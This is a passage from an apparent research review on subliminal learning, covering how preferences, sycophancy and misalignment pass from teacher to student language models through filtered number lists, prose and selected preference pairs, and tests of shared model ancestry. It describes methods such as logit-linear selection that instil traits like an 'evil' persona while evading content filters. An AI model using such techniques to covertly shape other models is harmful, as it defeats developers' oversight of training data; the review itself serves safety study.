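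The vectors also helped to predict which preferences students would acquire. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the animals that the model could be steered to name were mostly the ones that students came to prefer after training on numbers (rank correlation 0.75). Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire preferences for those animals either.

This account explains how a student could acquire a preference for cats from a list of numbers. Adding a cat vector makes a model mention cats, and the filter removes those mentions. But the vector also changes unrelated choices, including which numbers the model writes. A copy of the same network can reproduce those changes by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Students also learned random steering vectors from numbers, although those vectors produced no recognizable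 trait.

In a different network, a cat vector would disturb the numbers in a different way, so learning it shouldn't help the student to imitate the teacher. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using four animals and six emotions. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it then predicted text that either model had written under that trait. If $L_0$ is the loss without steering and $L_v$ the loss with it, the measure is

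$$\frac{L_0 - L_v}{L_0}$$

which is positive when the vector helps. Vectors generally helped a model to predict its own text. OLMo's vectors raised the loss on Qwen's numbers, so they made its predictions worse. When the experimenters compared two versions of OLMo 3, Instruct and Think, each version's vectors helped with the other's numbers as well as its own.

The result fits the absence of transfer between Qwen and OLMo in their training experiments, but the test may not be very sensitive. OLMo's vectors also failed to help with Qwen's unfiltered prose, where the animals and emotions were plain to read. If a happiness vector doesn't help OLMo predict happy prose from Qwen, its failure on numbers is weaker evidence about hidden signals. A strong push can also overshoot, raising the loss where a small step in the same direction, like those taken in training, would have lowered it.

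The account may not extend to the digit classifiers that much of the theory is based on. When Blank and colleagues trained only the constant terms in such a network, which is roughly equivalent to learning steering vectors, the student's accuracy stayed near 10%.

### Abilities that one vector reproduces poorly

Dubiński and colleagues object that students can learn more than a single vector conveys. They trained a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples from a small neural network with random weights that turned four whole numbers into four others. The teacher then continued word lists and answered ordinary requests, and a student learned from its probabilities after a filter had removed digits and task-related words. Neither model could have learned this function from internet text, and nothing in the student's data described it.

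Each model's score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct answers that its predictions explain. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. A simple linear formula fitted to the teacher's examples scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's more complicated behaviour. A single steering vector trained directly on the task did about as well as the student, at 0.39. But adding 0.5 to every input lowered the vector's score to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29.

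Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector reached 48.8% accuracy, between one kind of subliminal student (44.1%) and another (59.8%). On strings with 11 to 15 occurrences of the letter, more than any training example contained, the vector scored 0% and the stronger student 11.1%.

This is good evidence that subliminal learning does not always amount to adding one constant vector at one layer. It is weaker evidence about favourite animals, since such a vector may be enough to transfer those preferences. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their vector on solved examples of the task, while the student learned from unrelated text, and the vector and the student might have generalized differently for that reason alone. They consider steering a plausible explanation of some transfer.

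The limits of a single vector may not matter much when choosing a student. If a trait requires a change more complex than a single vector, a different network would presumably have even more trouble reconstructing that change from unrelated text. Letter counting did not pass from Qwen to Nemotron, which is consistent with this, but that is only one pair of models.

### Accidents in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the connection in the weights. A model might link cats with the number nine because of the saying about nine lives, and any model trained on enough English could learn the same link. The link might also be accidental, arising from the random initial weights or from fitting many concepts into limited space. They reasoned that random noise should obscure meaningful links and create more accidental ones.

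They therefore changed each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W + \sigma\,\operatorname{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of random numbers and $\sigma$ was 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama they had to leave the attention weights alone to keep the model coherent. They used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Averaged over ten draws of the noise, the change in preference after training on numbers was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

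The smaller effect in Llama may partly reflect a ceiling, because students of prompted Llama teachers already named the teacher's animal almost every time without noise. That result is surprising because Nief and colleagues had found almost no transfer between copies of the same model. It also makes it less likely that Llama is bad at learning from numbers, which was one possible reason Feng and colleagues saw "cat" in only a few percent of answers when Llama learned from Qwen.

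Noise shared by the teacher and student can evidently carry a preference, but this doesn't show that accidental links carry most of the signal in an unmodified model. Noise might strengthen transfer for another reason, such as making the student's preferences easier to change. Hadley and Gultepe did not try giving the teacher and student different noise, which would be more informative. If transfer fell steadily as the two copies grew more different, the experiment would imitate a gradual move from a copy of the teacher to an unrelated model.

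They also disagree with Blank and colleagues about prompted teachers. When they steered the teacher with a vector, the student's activations shifted along that vector, most strongly at the layer where they had applied it. They found no such peak when they gave the teacher a prompt instead. They also trained a single steering vector on the number lists in place of an ordinary student, which worked very well on lists from steered teachers but failed on lists from prompted ones. Similarly, Morgulis and Hewitt could recover the vector behind a steered teacher's numbers but, in preliminary attempts, not one behind a prompted teacher's.

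Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured what the cat prompt does while a model is preparing to write numbers. A student could match Blank and colleagues' vector without matching Hadley and Gultepe's. The failure to train a vector on prompted data is harder to explain, because if students of prompted teachers mostly learn one vector, it should be possible to learn that vector directly. However, the two groups used different models, and a prompt changes the activations at every layer, so a vector at a single layer may be too crude a substitute. Vectors can probably approximate a prompt's effect, but students seem to learn that effect less cleanly than they learn a real steering vector.

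### Changing a preference without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict computer-generated random numbers between 0 and 999. They then estimated how much training on each number would push the model towards naming elephants, using the same kind of inner product as in the gradient-step argument, here between the gradient from that number and the gradient that favours "elephant" over other animals. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the model and left some of the numbers out of the loss.

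The untrained model named elephants 17% of the time. Training without the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80%. Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants lowered it to almost zero, and leaving out numbers at random had little effect. In a complete random list, the pushes in the two directions roughly cancel, so removing the numbers on one side leaves a net push in the other direction.

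The effect was spread across many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers from most to least favourable to elephants and left out one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they left out the most favourable tenth to 50% when they left out the least favourable. This is consistent with the work on divergence tokens, because a real teacher's signal may be concentrated in a few places even if a student could learn a preference from many.

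Long and Paulo also report that the most effective numbers vary between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different seed or data order, and seem to shift during a single model's training. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers using the original model instead of one that had already trained on random numbers, the elephant rate reached only 25 to 28%. They describe the work as preliminary, and the method works best on models that treat multi-digit numbers as single tokens.

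If this holds up, a number's effect on a preference depends mainly on the student. The teacher writes some numbers more often than others, and training a copy of the teacher on those numbers shifts it toward the teacher's preference. In an unrelated student, the same numbers would strengthen some preferences and weaken others, roughly at random. A developer who chose such a student would probably avoid the teacher's preference but might get small, unpredictable changes in others.

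### Students that acquire a related trait

Zhao and Zhong, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found a more regular link between traits and numbers than Hadley and Gultepe, who expect it to be so irregular that prompts about tigers and lions needn't produce similar lists. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours and measured the change in each student's log-probability for all 30 colours, then did the same for animals and cities. In students of the teacher whose favourite colour was emerald, for instance, the log-probability of green could rise more than that of emerald.

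In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of the same colour. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion, one student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 more than a control student's, but for "vermilion" it rose by only 0.16 more.

The pattern of transfer between groups was similar in five models from four developers, with median correlations between models of 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours. This similarity does not show that the models use a common code, because the teacher and student always started from the same checkpoint. Each model may place emerald near green and still connect both with its own set of numbers. Even a completely arbitrary link can preserve such similarities if small changes in the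 trait cause small changes in the numbers. The results therefore count against the most irregular version of the noise account, but not against accidental links in general.

Zhao and Zhong also compared several ways of predicting which traits would transfer. In 12 settings with Qwen, the effect of steering the student with a vector taken from the teacher's prompt correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. The correlations for the three measures based on entangled tokens never exceeded 0.44 and were often close to zero. These results support Blank and colleagues' account more than token entanglement, at least for prompted preferences and students that share the teacher's base model.

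These findings suggest that tests on students from other families could miss related changes, because they have mostly counted only the teacher's own trait. For example, a Llama student of a Qwen teacher that favoured vermilion might drift towards red without anyone noticing. Students also change early in training in a way that has little to do with the teacher. Qwen overwhelmingly favoured blue before training, but after 43 steps this preference had weakened with 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had gained. This is another reason to compare cross-family students with controls.

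### What the accounts predict for another family

A simple model makes the predictions easier to compare. Let $n_A$ be the change that a trait causes in model $A$'s choice of numbers, and $n_B$ the change that it would cause in model $B$. Suppose that transfer from $A$ to $B$ is roughly proportional to the overlap $n_A \cdot n_B$, and divide each change into a common part $c$ and a part peculiar to the model:

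$$n_A = c + s_A, \qquad n_B = c + s_B$$

If the parts peculiar to each family are unrelated to each other and to the common part $c$, the expected overlap is $\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert s_A\rVert^2$ for a copy of the teacher and $\lVert c\rVert^2$ for a student from another family. If the common part made up 5% of the copy's overlap, the student from another family would get about 5% as much transfer as the copy.

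A strict reading of Hadley and Gultepe's account implies that $c$ is zero, which is hard to reconcile with the transfer between Pythia and OLMo. A milder version, in which most of the link is accidental, fits the evidence much better. It would also help explain why sharing the teacher's initial weights made a difference in Pythia, but not why it made no detectable difference in OLMo.

Token entanglement leads to the same prediction for arbitrary pairs such as "Owl" and "087", but to a different one where related words have similar vectors in both models. Blank and colleagues think the side effects of steering are unlikely to carry over to another model, which still allows for a small part that both models share. Their account needs the least revision, though it doesn't explain where the shared part comes from.

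Chance could also produce some cross-family transfer without any common part, because $s_A$ and $s_B$ will rarely be exactly unrelated. If chance were the cause, though, the student should be about as likely to move away from the teacher's trait as towards it, and other traits should move as well. Between different Pythia models, students of teachers with a preference for dogs gained several points for dogs and almost nothing for other animals, which suggests a common part. Nobody has ruled out chance as the explanation for the few percent of "cat" answers that Llama gave after learning from Qwen.

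It is unclear what the common part consists of, but it could be meaningful. When Blank and colleagues filtered number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, they told the judge to look for nines, for 18 (roughly the hours a cat sleeps) and for the character codes that spell "cat". A faint excess of such numbers would be a semantic signal that any model could pick up if it associated them with cats. Models that learned from much the same web pages might also have acquired similar number patterns that no reader would recognize as meaningful. The common part should be far larger in prose, because a vector that makes one model write warmly about cats produces sentences that every other model can connect with cats.

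## Experiments on traits carried by meaning

The example of Olmo 3 learning from QwQ-32B suggests that a student from another family can learn whatever a text's meaning conveys, including traits that the student's developer doesn't want. Experiments have tested this with traits ranging from openly harmful advice to preferences that a filter had mostly removed from the training data.

### Openly expressed traits

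The clearest examples come from research on *emergent misalignment*. In *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly far outside coding, for instance by endorsing extremist politics. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, later studies found the same effect across model families and sizes, and when models were trained on bad medical or financial advice instead of code.

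That paper also trained models from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo) on openly misaligned answers. Its dataset crosses three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 combinations, and each prompt has an aligned and a misaligned answer. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on the misaligned answers from one combination, then tested it on the others and on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. A judge scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

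Misalignment spread widely in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct supported the same conclusions. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to give harmful tutoring about money too, but would write fewer harmful summaries.

The source of the misaligned answers, whether a person or a model, can share a base with at most one of those three families, so at least two of the students learned to misbehave from a source that didn't share their base. This shows that an openly expressed trait can pass between different bases, though the difference may still affect how much of it passes. Measuring that effect would require training the same student on equally harmful answers from a source that shares its base and from one that doesn't.

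When the text expresses a trait openly, developers have better remedies than changing the student's family. They can filter out harmful answers and, if some get through, fine-tune the student on aligned ones. Such fine-tuning brought the misalignment rate close to zero with answers from almost any of the 12 combinations, whichever task had caused the problem. But someone has to notice the trait first, which is harder when the text expresses it only faintly.

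### Meaning that survives a filter

According to Feng and colleagues, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences passed between model families through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. Feng and colleagues also cite *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (Shah, Chooi and colleagues, 2026), which found that influence reaches a different model less readily through numbers than through natural language.

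We would expect this result if prose carries meaning that models from every family can pick up and number lists mostly don't. But prose also uses a much larger vocabulary and gives the writer far more choices, which leaves more room for patterns that mean nothing to a reader. If models from different families share some of those patterns, prose would transfer traits between families more easily even if its meaning played no part.

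Most researchers who have examined the filtered answers favour the simpler explanation that a faint semantic signal survived the filter, which is called *semantic leakage*. Conmy argued for this in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, as did Casademunt, de la Fuente and colleagues in *Phantom Transfer Works via Extremely Subtle Semantic Cues* (2026), but the two are not independent because Conmy is an author of both. The best evidence is that people, who share no weights with the teacher, can often name the preference after reading the data, as can language-model judges.

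Feng and colleagues tested the explanation on the Catholicism corpus, in which about one row in two hundred contains a word such as "grace" or "reverence". They gave a sample to a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the original judging instructions. It rejected about half of the rows with such words and 2% of the others. They then had the same teacher write a new corpus, filtered it with Gemini, and trained students on what remained. Those students named Catholicism about half as often with a rank-1 adapter, and the reduction was greater at rank 256.

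At those rejection rates, Gemini would remove only a little over 2% of the original rows. If the new corpus was similar, a small share of the answers carried much of the preference. However, the comparison has one seed, and the teacher wrote the second corpus from scratch, so the two corpora differ in more than their filter. The half of the preference that survived could come from traces that Gemini missed or from patterns that no judge could recognize.

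Leakage is hard to remove with a list of suspicious words. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that different teachers express the same bias through different words, so a list based on one teacher's answers may miss another's. The paper instead treats bias as a property of the text alone and searches an open vocabulary for it, so the biases don't have to be named in advance. The search doesn't need access to any model's internals, so a signal it can find is in principle available to a student of any family.

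### Logit-linear selection

A model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with an existing preference dataset, the kind developers use to teach a model which kinds of answer to give. Each prompt comes with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. They give a model an instruction that describes a trait, and rank the pairs by how much the instruction makes the model favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. They then train a student on the highest-ranked pairs, without the instruction. They call this method *logit-linear selection*.

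The traits included a favourite animal, a habit of replying in a foreign language, and the persona of an evil ruler. The experimenters removed examples directly related to the trait and used only English text in the language experiments, according to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the method's developers. The students still acquired the traits. According to the conference abstract, the effect of a selected subset persists across models with different architectures.

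The method relies on a regularity called *log-linearity*. For an instruction $s$, a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, a language model's log-probability for the response is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(p, r)\rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ depends only on the instruction, and $\psi(p,r)$ only on the prompt and response. About 10,000 dimensions are enough for a good approximation. If $\varnothing$ stands for no instruction, "You really love owls" corresponds to the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$. Almost every example in a dataset, even one unrelated to owls, leans slightly towards or away from that direction. As in Long and Paulo's experiment with random numbers, these small leanings largely cancel in the full dataset but add up in a selected subset.

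An idealized calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose each pair pulls a student towards or away from the trait, and the pulls follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one unit. The pulls of 25,000 random pairs would typically add up to about 158 units ($\sqrt{25{,}000}$), in either direction. The 25,000 pairs, out of 740,000, that pull most strongly towards the trait would average about 2.2 units each, for a total of around 55,000.

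The same pairs would pull somewhat differently on a student from another family. If the correlation between the pulls on the two models were only 0.05, the selected pairs would still have a total pull of about 2,800 units on that student, far more than chance would produce. Selection can therefore affect a student from another family even if a pair's pull on one model is a poor predictor of its pull on the other. These figures only illustrate the principle, because real pulls are not independent and training doesn't simply add them up.

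Syla and Li explain that the theory assumes the vectors $\psi(p,r)$ are approximately the same in different models. This is a working hypothesis, but they cite some support for it. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) found that linear relationships of this kind are consistent across language models. The underlying structure is absent in untrained networks and appears during pretraining. This account depends on two models having learned similar things, whereas the gradient-step theorem requires them to have started with the same weights.

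This complicates the rule about model families. A developer who trains a Llama model on answers written by people might think the rule doesn't apply, even though a Qwen model chose which answers to keep. Feng and colleagues point out that language models now filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge outputs, as well as write training data. Comparing the student's family only with the writer's would miss the models in those other roles, and if selected data can carry traits between families, comparing those too may not help much.

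Selection can't produce every trait from every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to choose preference pairs that should make a student more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. This worked with Tulu 2.5, a large general preference dataset, but made no meaningful difference with *delta-learning* data, in which the preferred answer comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. Perhaps the delta-learning pairs all differ in much the same way, so it matters little which ones are selected.

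As with number lists, regularization strengthens the effect. Feng and colleagues found that selected pairs had more effect when a stronger penalty kept the student close to its original behaviour, and that students barely acquired the preference when the penalty was weak.

### Sycophancy and misalignment in five students

The most informative test across families comes from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in Tulu 2.5, once with an instruction to be extremely sycophantic and once with an instruction to be evil. They scored only the opening words of each response. They trained five students on each selection: OLMo-2 itself, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Essential AI's Rnj-1-Instruct. OLMo-3 shares a family name with the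 selecting model but not its weights, and the other three come from different developers.

Each student answered 500 factual questions in a sycophancy test, with the user tentatively suggesting an answer to each. The score is the student's accuracy when the suggestion was right minus its accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, so a model that ignores suggestions scores about zero. To measure misalignment, a judge read answers to 35 open-ended questions and counted those that were harmful but coherent. The coherence threshold was 25 out of 100, lower than the usual 50, because many answers below 50 made sense but focused more on being evil than on answering the question.

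All five students became more sycophantic after training on the sycophancy pairs and more misaligned after training on the misalignment pairs. They changed more than students trained on 25,000 random pairs from the same dataset, so preference training in general was not the cause. A further control using pairs selected for an unrelated instruction would test whether selection itself has side effects.

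Hu and colleagues also tried to discover what a student would learn from the pairs. Their method, *SALVE*, searches for a system prompt that would make an untrained model favour the preferred answers. It first trains a block of input vectors that need not correspond to words. It then asks the model to state its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, uses them to predict five ways in which training might change behaviour. The score is the share of attempts in which at least one prediction matches the intended trait. The table gives each student's average over three searches.

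| Student | Sycophancy pairs | Misalignment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B (selected the pairs) | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Rnj-1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.87 |

On random pairs, the scores were almost always zero. In one exception, a search with Llama returned an empty prompt, and Claude guessed sycophancy in 40% of its attempts. Sycophancy is evidently a natural guess when the prompt gives no information, so the lower scores in that column should be read with some caution. Qwen's 0.30, for example, comes from one search that scored 0.9 and two that scored zero.

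These scores measure how well a written prompt captures the trait, not how much the student changed, but they show no consistent advantage for OLMo-2, the model that selected the pairs. For sycophancy, it scored lower than both OLMo-3 and Rnj-1. The misalignment prompts are also very similar. One from Qwen describes an entity that exists to spread misery, and one from Rnj-1 calls for deliberately destructive advice. This similarity suggests that the pairs OLMo-2 selected share something that all of these models associate with malice.

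The individual pairs may also be less innocuous than the theory implies. Hu and colleagues convert each pair's selection score $w$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-0.08w})$, and report an average of about 0.73. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w \approx \frac{1}{0.08}\,\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 12.4$$

In a typical selected pair, then, the instruction multiplied the odds of the preferred opening over the rejected one by $e^{12.4}$, which is more than 100,000. That change is spread over a few dozen tokens, so no single word has to stand out. But someone who knew the trait and compared the two openings might often see why the sycophantic or evil instruction raised the odds of the preferred one. Aden-Ali and colleagues describe most examples as semantically unrelated to the trait, which may be true of the answers' topics but not of their tone.

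### Does crossing families show that a signal has meaning?

Small transfers through bare numbers, between Pythia and OLMo and from Qwen to Llama, suggest that non-semantic signals can cross between model families. The fact that a trait crossed families therefore doesn't prove that meaning carried it.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the inference is worth. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the signal is semantic and $C$ the observation that the trait crossed families:

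$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(\text{not } M \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}$$

In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo counted as transfer. Suppose, for illustration, that a trait carried by meaning would transfer between families 90% of the time. Observing a transfer would then raise the odds that meaning carries the trait about sixfold, which would turn a probability of 50% into 87%. This is useful evidence but not proof. A large effect would be better evidence than a small one, because most of the transfers between Pythia and OLMo were small.

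Even those small transfers might depend on meaning. For example, a cat-loving teacher's lists might contain slightly more nines than expected. The inference would then hold, but only if "meaning" includes patterns so faint that no reader has found them.

Models could also share patterns that have no meaning. Syla and Li report that the linear relationships in Golowich and colleagues' study persisted even when the continuations were random, nonsensical tokens, so agreement between models needn't come from understanding the same sentences. If models from different families behave similarly on nonsense, a trait could alter that behaviour in similar ways in each, and training on the altered text could then pass the trait on. No one has shown that this happens.

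The inference fails because a transfer test shows whether a model from another family can use a signal, while a reading test shows whether the signal means anything to a reader. The two results usually agree, but they can differ.

| | A student from another family can learn from it | Mainly students with the teacher's base can |
|---|---|---|
| **A reader can recognize it** | Harmful advice; words such as "reverence" | No clear example |
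| **No reader has recognized it** | The small part of the number signal that crosses families | Most of the signal in number lists |

The reverse inference, that a trait had no semantic signal because it did not transfer, is even weaker, since students sometimes fail to learn what the data contains. Hu and colleagues found that two Llama models barely changed after standard training on numbers written by copies of themselves that had been told to love an animal. Yet SALVE could recover the animal from the same numbers. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, both models acquired preferences.

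Prose can also carry a signal unrelated to its meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a biased teacher paraphrases sentences that the experimenters supply, so it controls the wording but not the content. The teacher and student are copies of the same model. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, the bias passes through faithful paraphrases and even through text that explicitly contradicts it. A trait that passes through prose is therefore not necessarily carried by the meaning of the text.

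### Separating the two routes

Text that contradicts the teacher's preference offers an unusually clean test, because it can separate the effect of meaning from that of any non-semantic signal. If a teacher that prefers owls paraphrases sentences that disparage owls, the content should weaken a student's preference for owls, while any non-semantic signal should strengthen it. Both effects would act on a copy of the teacher, and existing results suggest that the non-semantic effect can be the stronger one. That effect should be much weaker in a student from another family, so the student should move away from owls. If it moved towards owls instead, that would be strong evidence that a signal other than the stated meaning can cross families.

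Even a faithful paraphrase can leak some meaning, though. "Respectful" and "reverent" can fit the same sentence, but "reverent" has religious overtones. Blind reading would help detect this. Readers who hadn't been told the trait would try to say how samples from a biased teacher differ from those of a neutral one.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.4-mini. They showed it the teacher's number lists, let it propose system prompts that might explain them, and told it how well each prompt fit. GPT-5.4-mini found the teacher's rule in all five runs when the rule was to use only the digits 6 and 7. But when the teacher had loved an animal, GPT-5.4-mini named the animal in none of 20 runs. SALVE, which used the same model that had written the numbers, named it in 18 of 20.

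SALVE succeeded on number lists with the model that wrote them, so it may have relied on that model's own peculiarities rather than any meaning in the lists. On the preference pairs, it also worked with models from other families. Running it on Qwen's cat numbers with Llama or OLMo would test whether an unrelated model can recover the preference. Success would point to a shared signal, and could reveal one even where ordinary training produced no visible transfer.

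Rewriting the data could show how large each part of the signal is. Suppose the transfer to a copy of the teacher is the sum of three parts: $m$ from meaning, $u$ from meaningless patterns that different families share, and $s$ from patterns peculiar to the teacher's base. A student from another family would get only $m + u$. If an unbiased model from a third family then rewrote every answer, keeping its meaning but replacing its wording, only $m$ should remain. Three measurements, each against a control student, would then be enough:

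$$s = T_{\text{copy}} - T_{\text{other}}, \qquad u = T_{\text{other}} - T_{\text{other, rewritten}}, \qquad m = T_{\text{other, rewritten}}$$

Suppose the trait rose by 60 points in the copy, 20 in the other family's student, and 15 in that student after rewriting. Then $s$ would be 40, $u$ 5, and $m$ 15. Changing the student's family would remove the 40 points but leave the other 20, 15 of which are due to meaning.

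The calculation assumes that both students learn equally readily. The earlier experiments give good reason to doubt this, so each student would also need a test with a teacher from its own family. The calculation also assumes that the rewriting preserves meaning exactly. If the rewriter removed faint religious overtones, $m$ would look too small and $u$ too large, so readers would also have to compare the original and rewritten answers.

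## Evidence from released models on shared ancestry and inherited behaviour

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew where their models came from. A developer choosing a student for someone else's dataset may have little more than the two models' names and model cards (the short descriptions released with them) to work out whether the teacher and student share weights. Released models offer a rough check on the laboratory results, because some companies have already trained students on text from another family's teacher.

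### Names that hide shared weights

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with six smaller models named DeepSeek-R1-Distill. According to DeepSeek's model card, the smaller ones started from existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. As with OpenThinker3-7B, judging a model's family by its developer can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, shares a pretrained checkpoint with Llama-3.1-8B.

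Published records sometimes disagree about which model a student was trained from. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* reproduces licence notes that name the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point for the 8B distilled model, while NVIDIA lists the Instruct version. The difference matters little here because both versions come from the same pretraining run. A model's ancestry isn't always clear from its name. Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B, as researchers confirmed by comparing the two models' weights.

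### A test that compares weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The test relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in a layer, which is unrelated in models that started separately but shared when one model descends from the other. Further training preserves this shared order because it changes the weights without moving the units.

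The test takes the same weight matrix from both models, with one row for each hidden unit, and computes the cosine similarity between every row in one and every row in the other. It then pairs up the rows to make the total similarity as high as possible. If unit $i$ in the first model pairs with unit $\pi(i)$ in the second, and the layer has $h$ units, the rank correlation between the two orderings is

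$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

In a layer with four units, $r$ is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and $r$ is 0. Real layers are far larger, which makes the test very sensitive. With 14,336 units, as in Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation between independent models would typically be within about 0.01 of zero, so a correlation of 0.1 would be practically impossible by chance.

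Each layer gives a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this well. The test combines the p-values from all $L$ layers by comparing

$$-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. Under standard training methods these p-values are exact, whatever text the models learned from. A developer who treats anything below 0.01 as a sign of shared ancestry will therefore wrongly flag 1% of independent pairs.

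Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also gave no false positive for two OLMo models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens.

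The results in the table show how little a name can reveal about a model's weights.

| Pair | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B and Miqu-70B | below $10^{-307}$ | related |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | no sign of shared weights |
| Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5 | below $10^{-307}$ | related |
| Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.1 | 0.16 | no sign of shared weights |

This version of the test can't compare models with different architectures, and someone could defeat it by shuffling a model's hidden units, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version for layers in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. Shuffling one set without shuffling the other in the same way breaks the model. The second version matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two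 matchings agree. Its output behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of independent models, though it isn't guaranteed to be one. The test still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 such layers with a wider layer trained from scratch.

This version also works after pruning, in which a developer shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model had supplied the layers of the smaller one. Llama 3.2-3B shows that a model can inherit much of the weights of a model of a different size. None of the transfer experiments described above tested a pair like this, so it may not fit Blank and colleagues' results, which suggested that a different size of Qwen might protect a student nearly as well as another company's model.

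A positive result doesn't show how two models are related. One may descend from the other, both may descend from a third, or they may share only their initial random weights, like the mislabelled PolyPythias variants. In that last case, much less of a trait would probably pass between them than between copies of one checkpoint. A negative result is more useful to a dataset builder, because models without common starting weights can't share a pretrained checkpoint either.

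Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if one learned from the other's outputs, so R1 and its Llama-based student are independent by their definition. That definition is right for checking whether two models share weights, but a developer can't use the test to find out what a model has already learned from other models' text.

### Closed teachers and borrowed text

Many of the most capable teachers are available only through an interface that returns text, so nobody outside the companies that built them can compare their weights with a student's. Comparing the models' behaviour is a poor substitute. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than those of some unrelated models did.

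More careful tests of outputs do better. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how similar two models' outputs are and compares the result with the similarity between unrelated models. In benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs that the test flagged were truly related, and it found 80 to 90% of all the related pairs. For someone trying to avoid shared ancestry, the 10 to 20% it missed are a more serious problem than the false positives. If a developer thought there was a 5% chance that a teacher and student were related, a negative result would reduce this to about 1% or less, provided the test performed as well on that pair. The benchmarked models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the test may not perform as well on a large commercial teacher.

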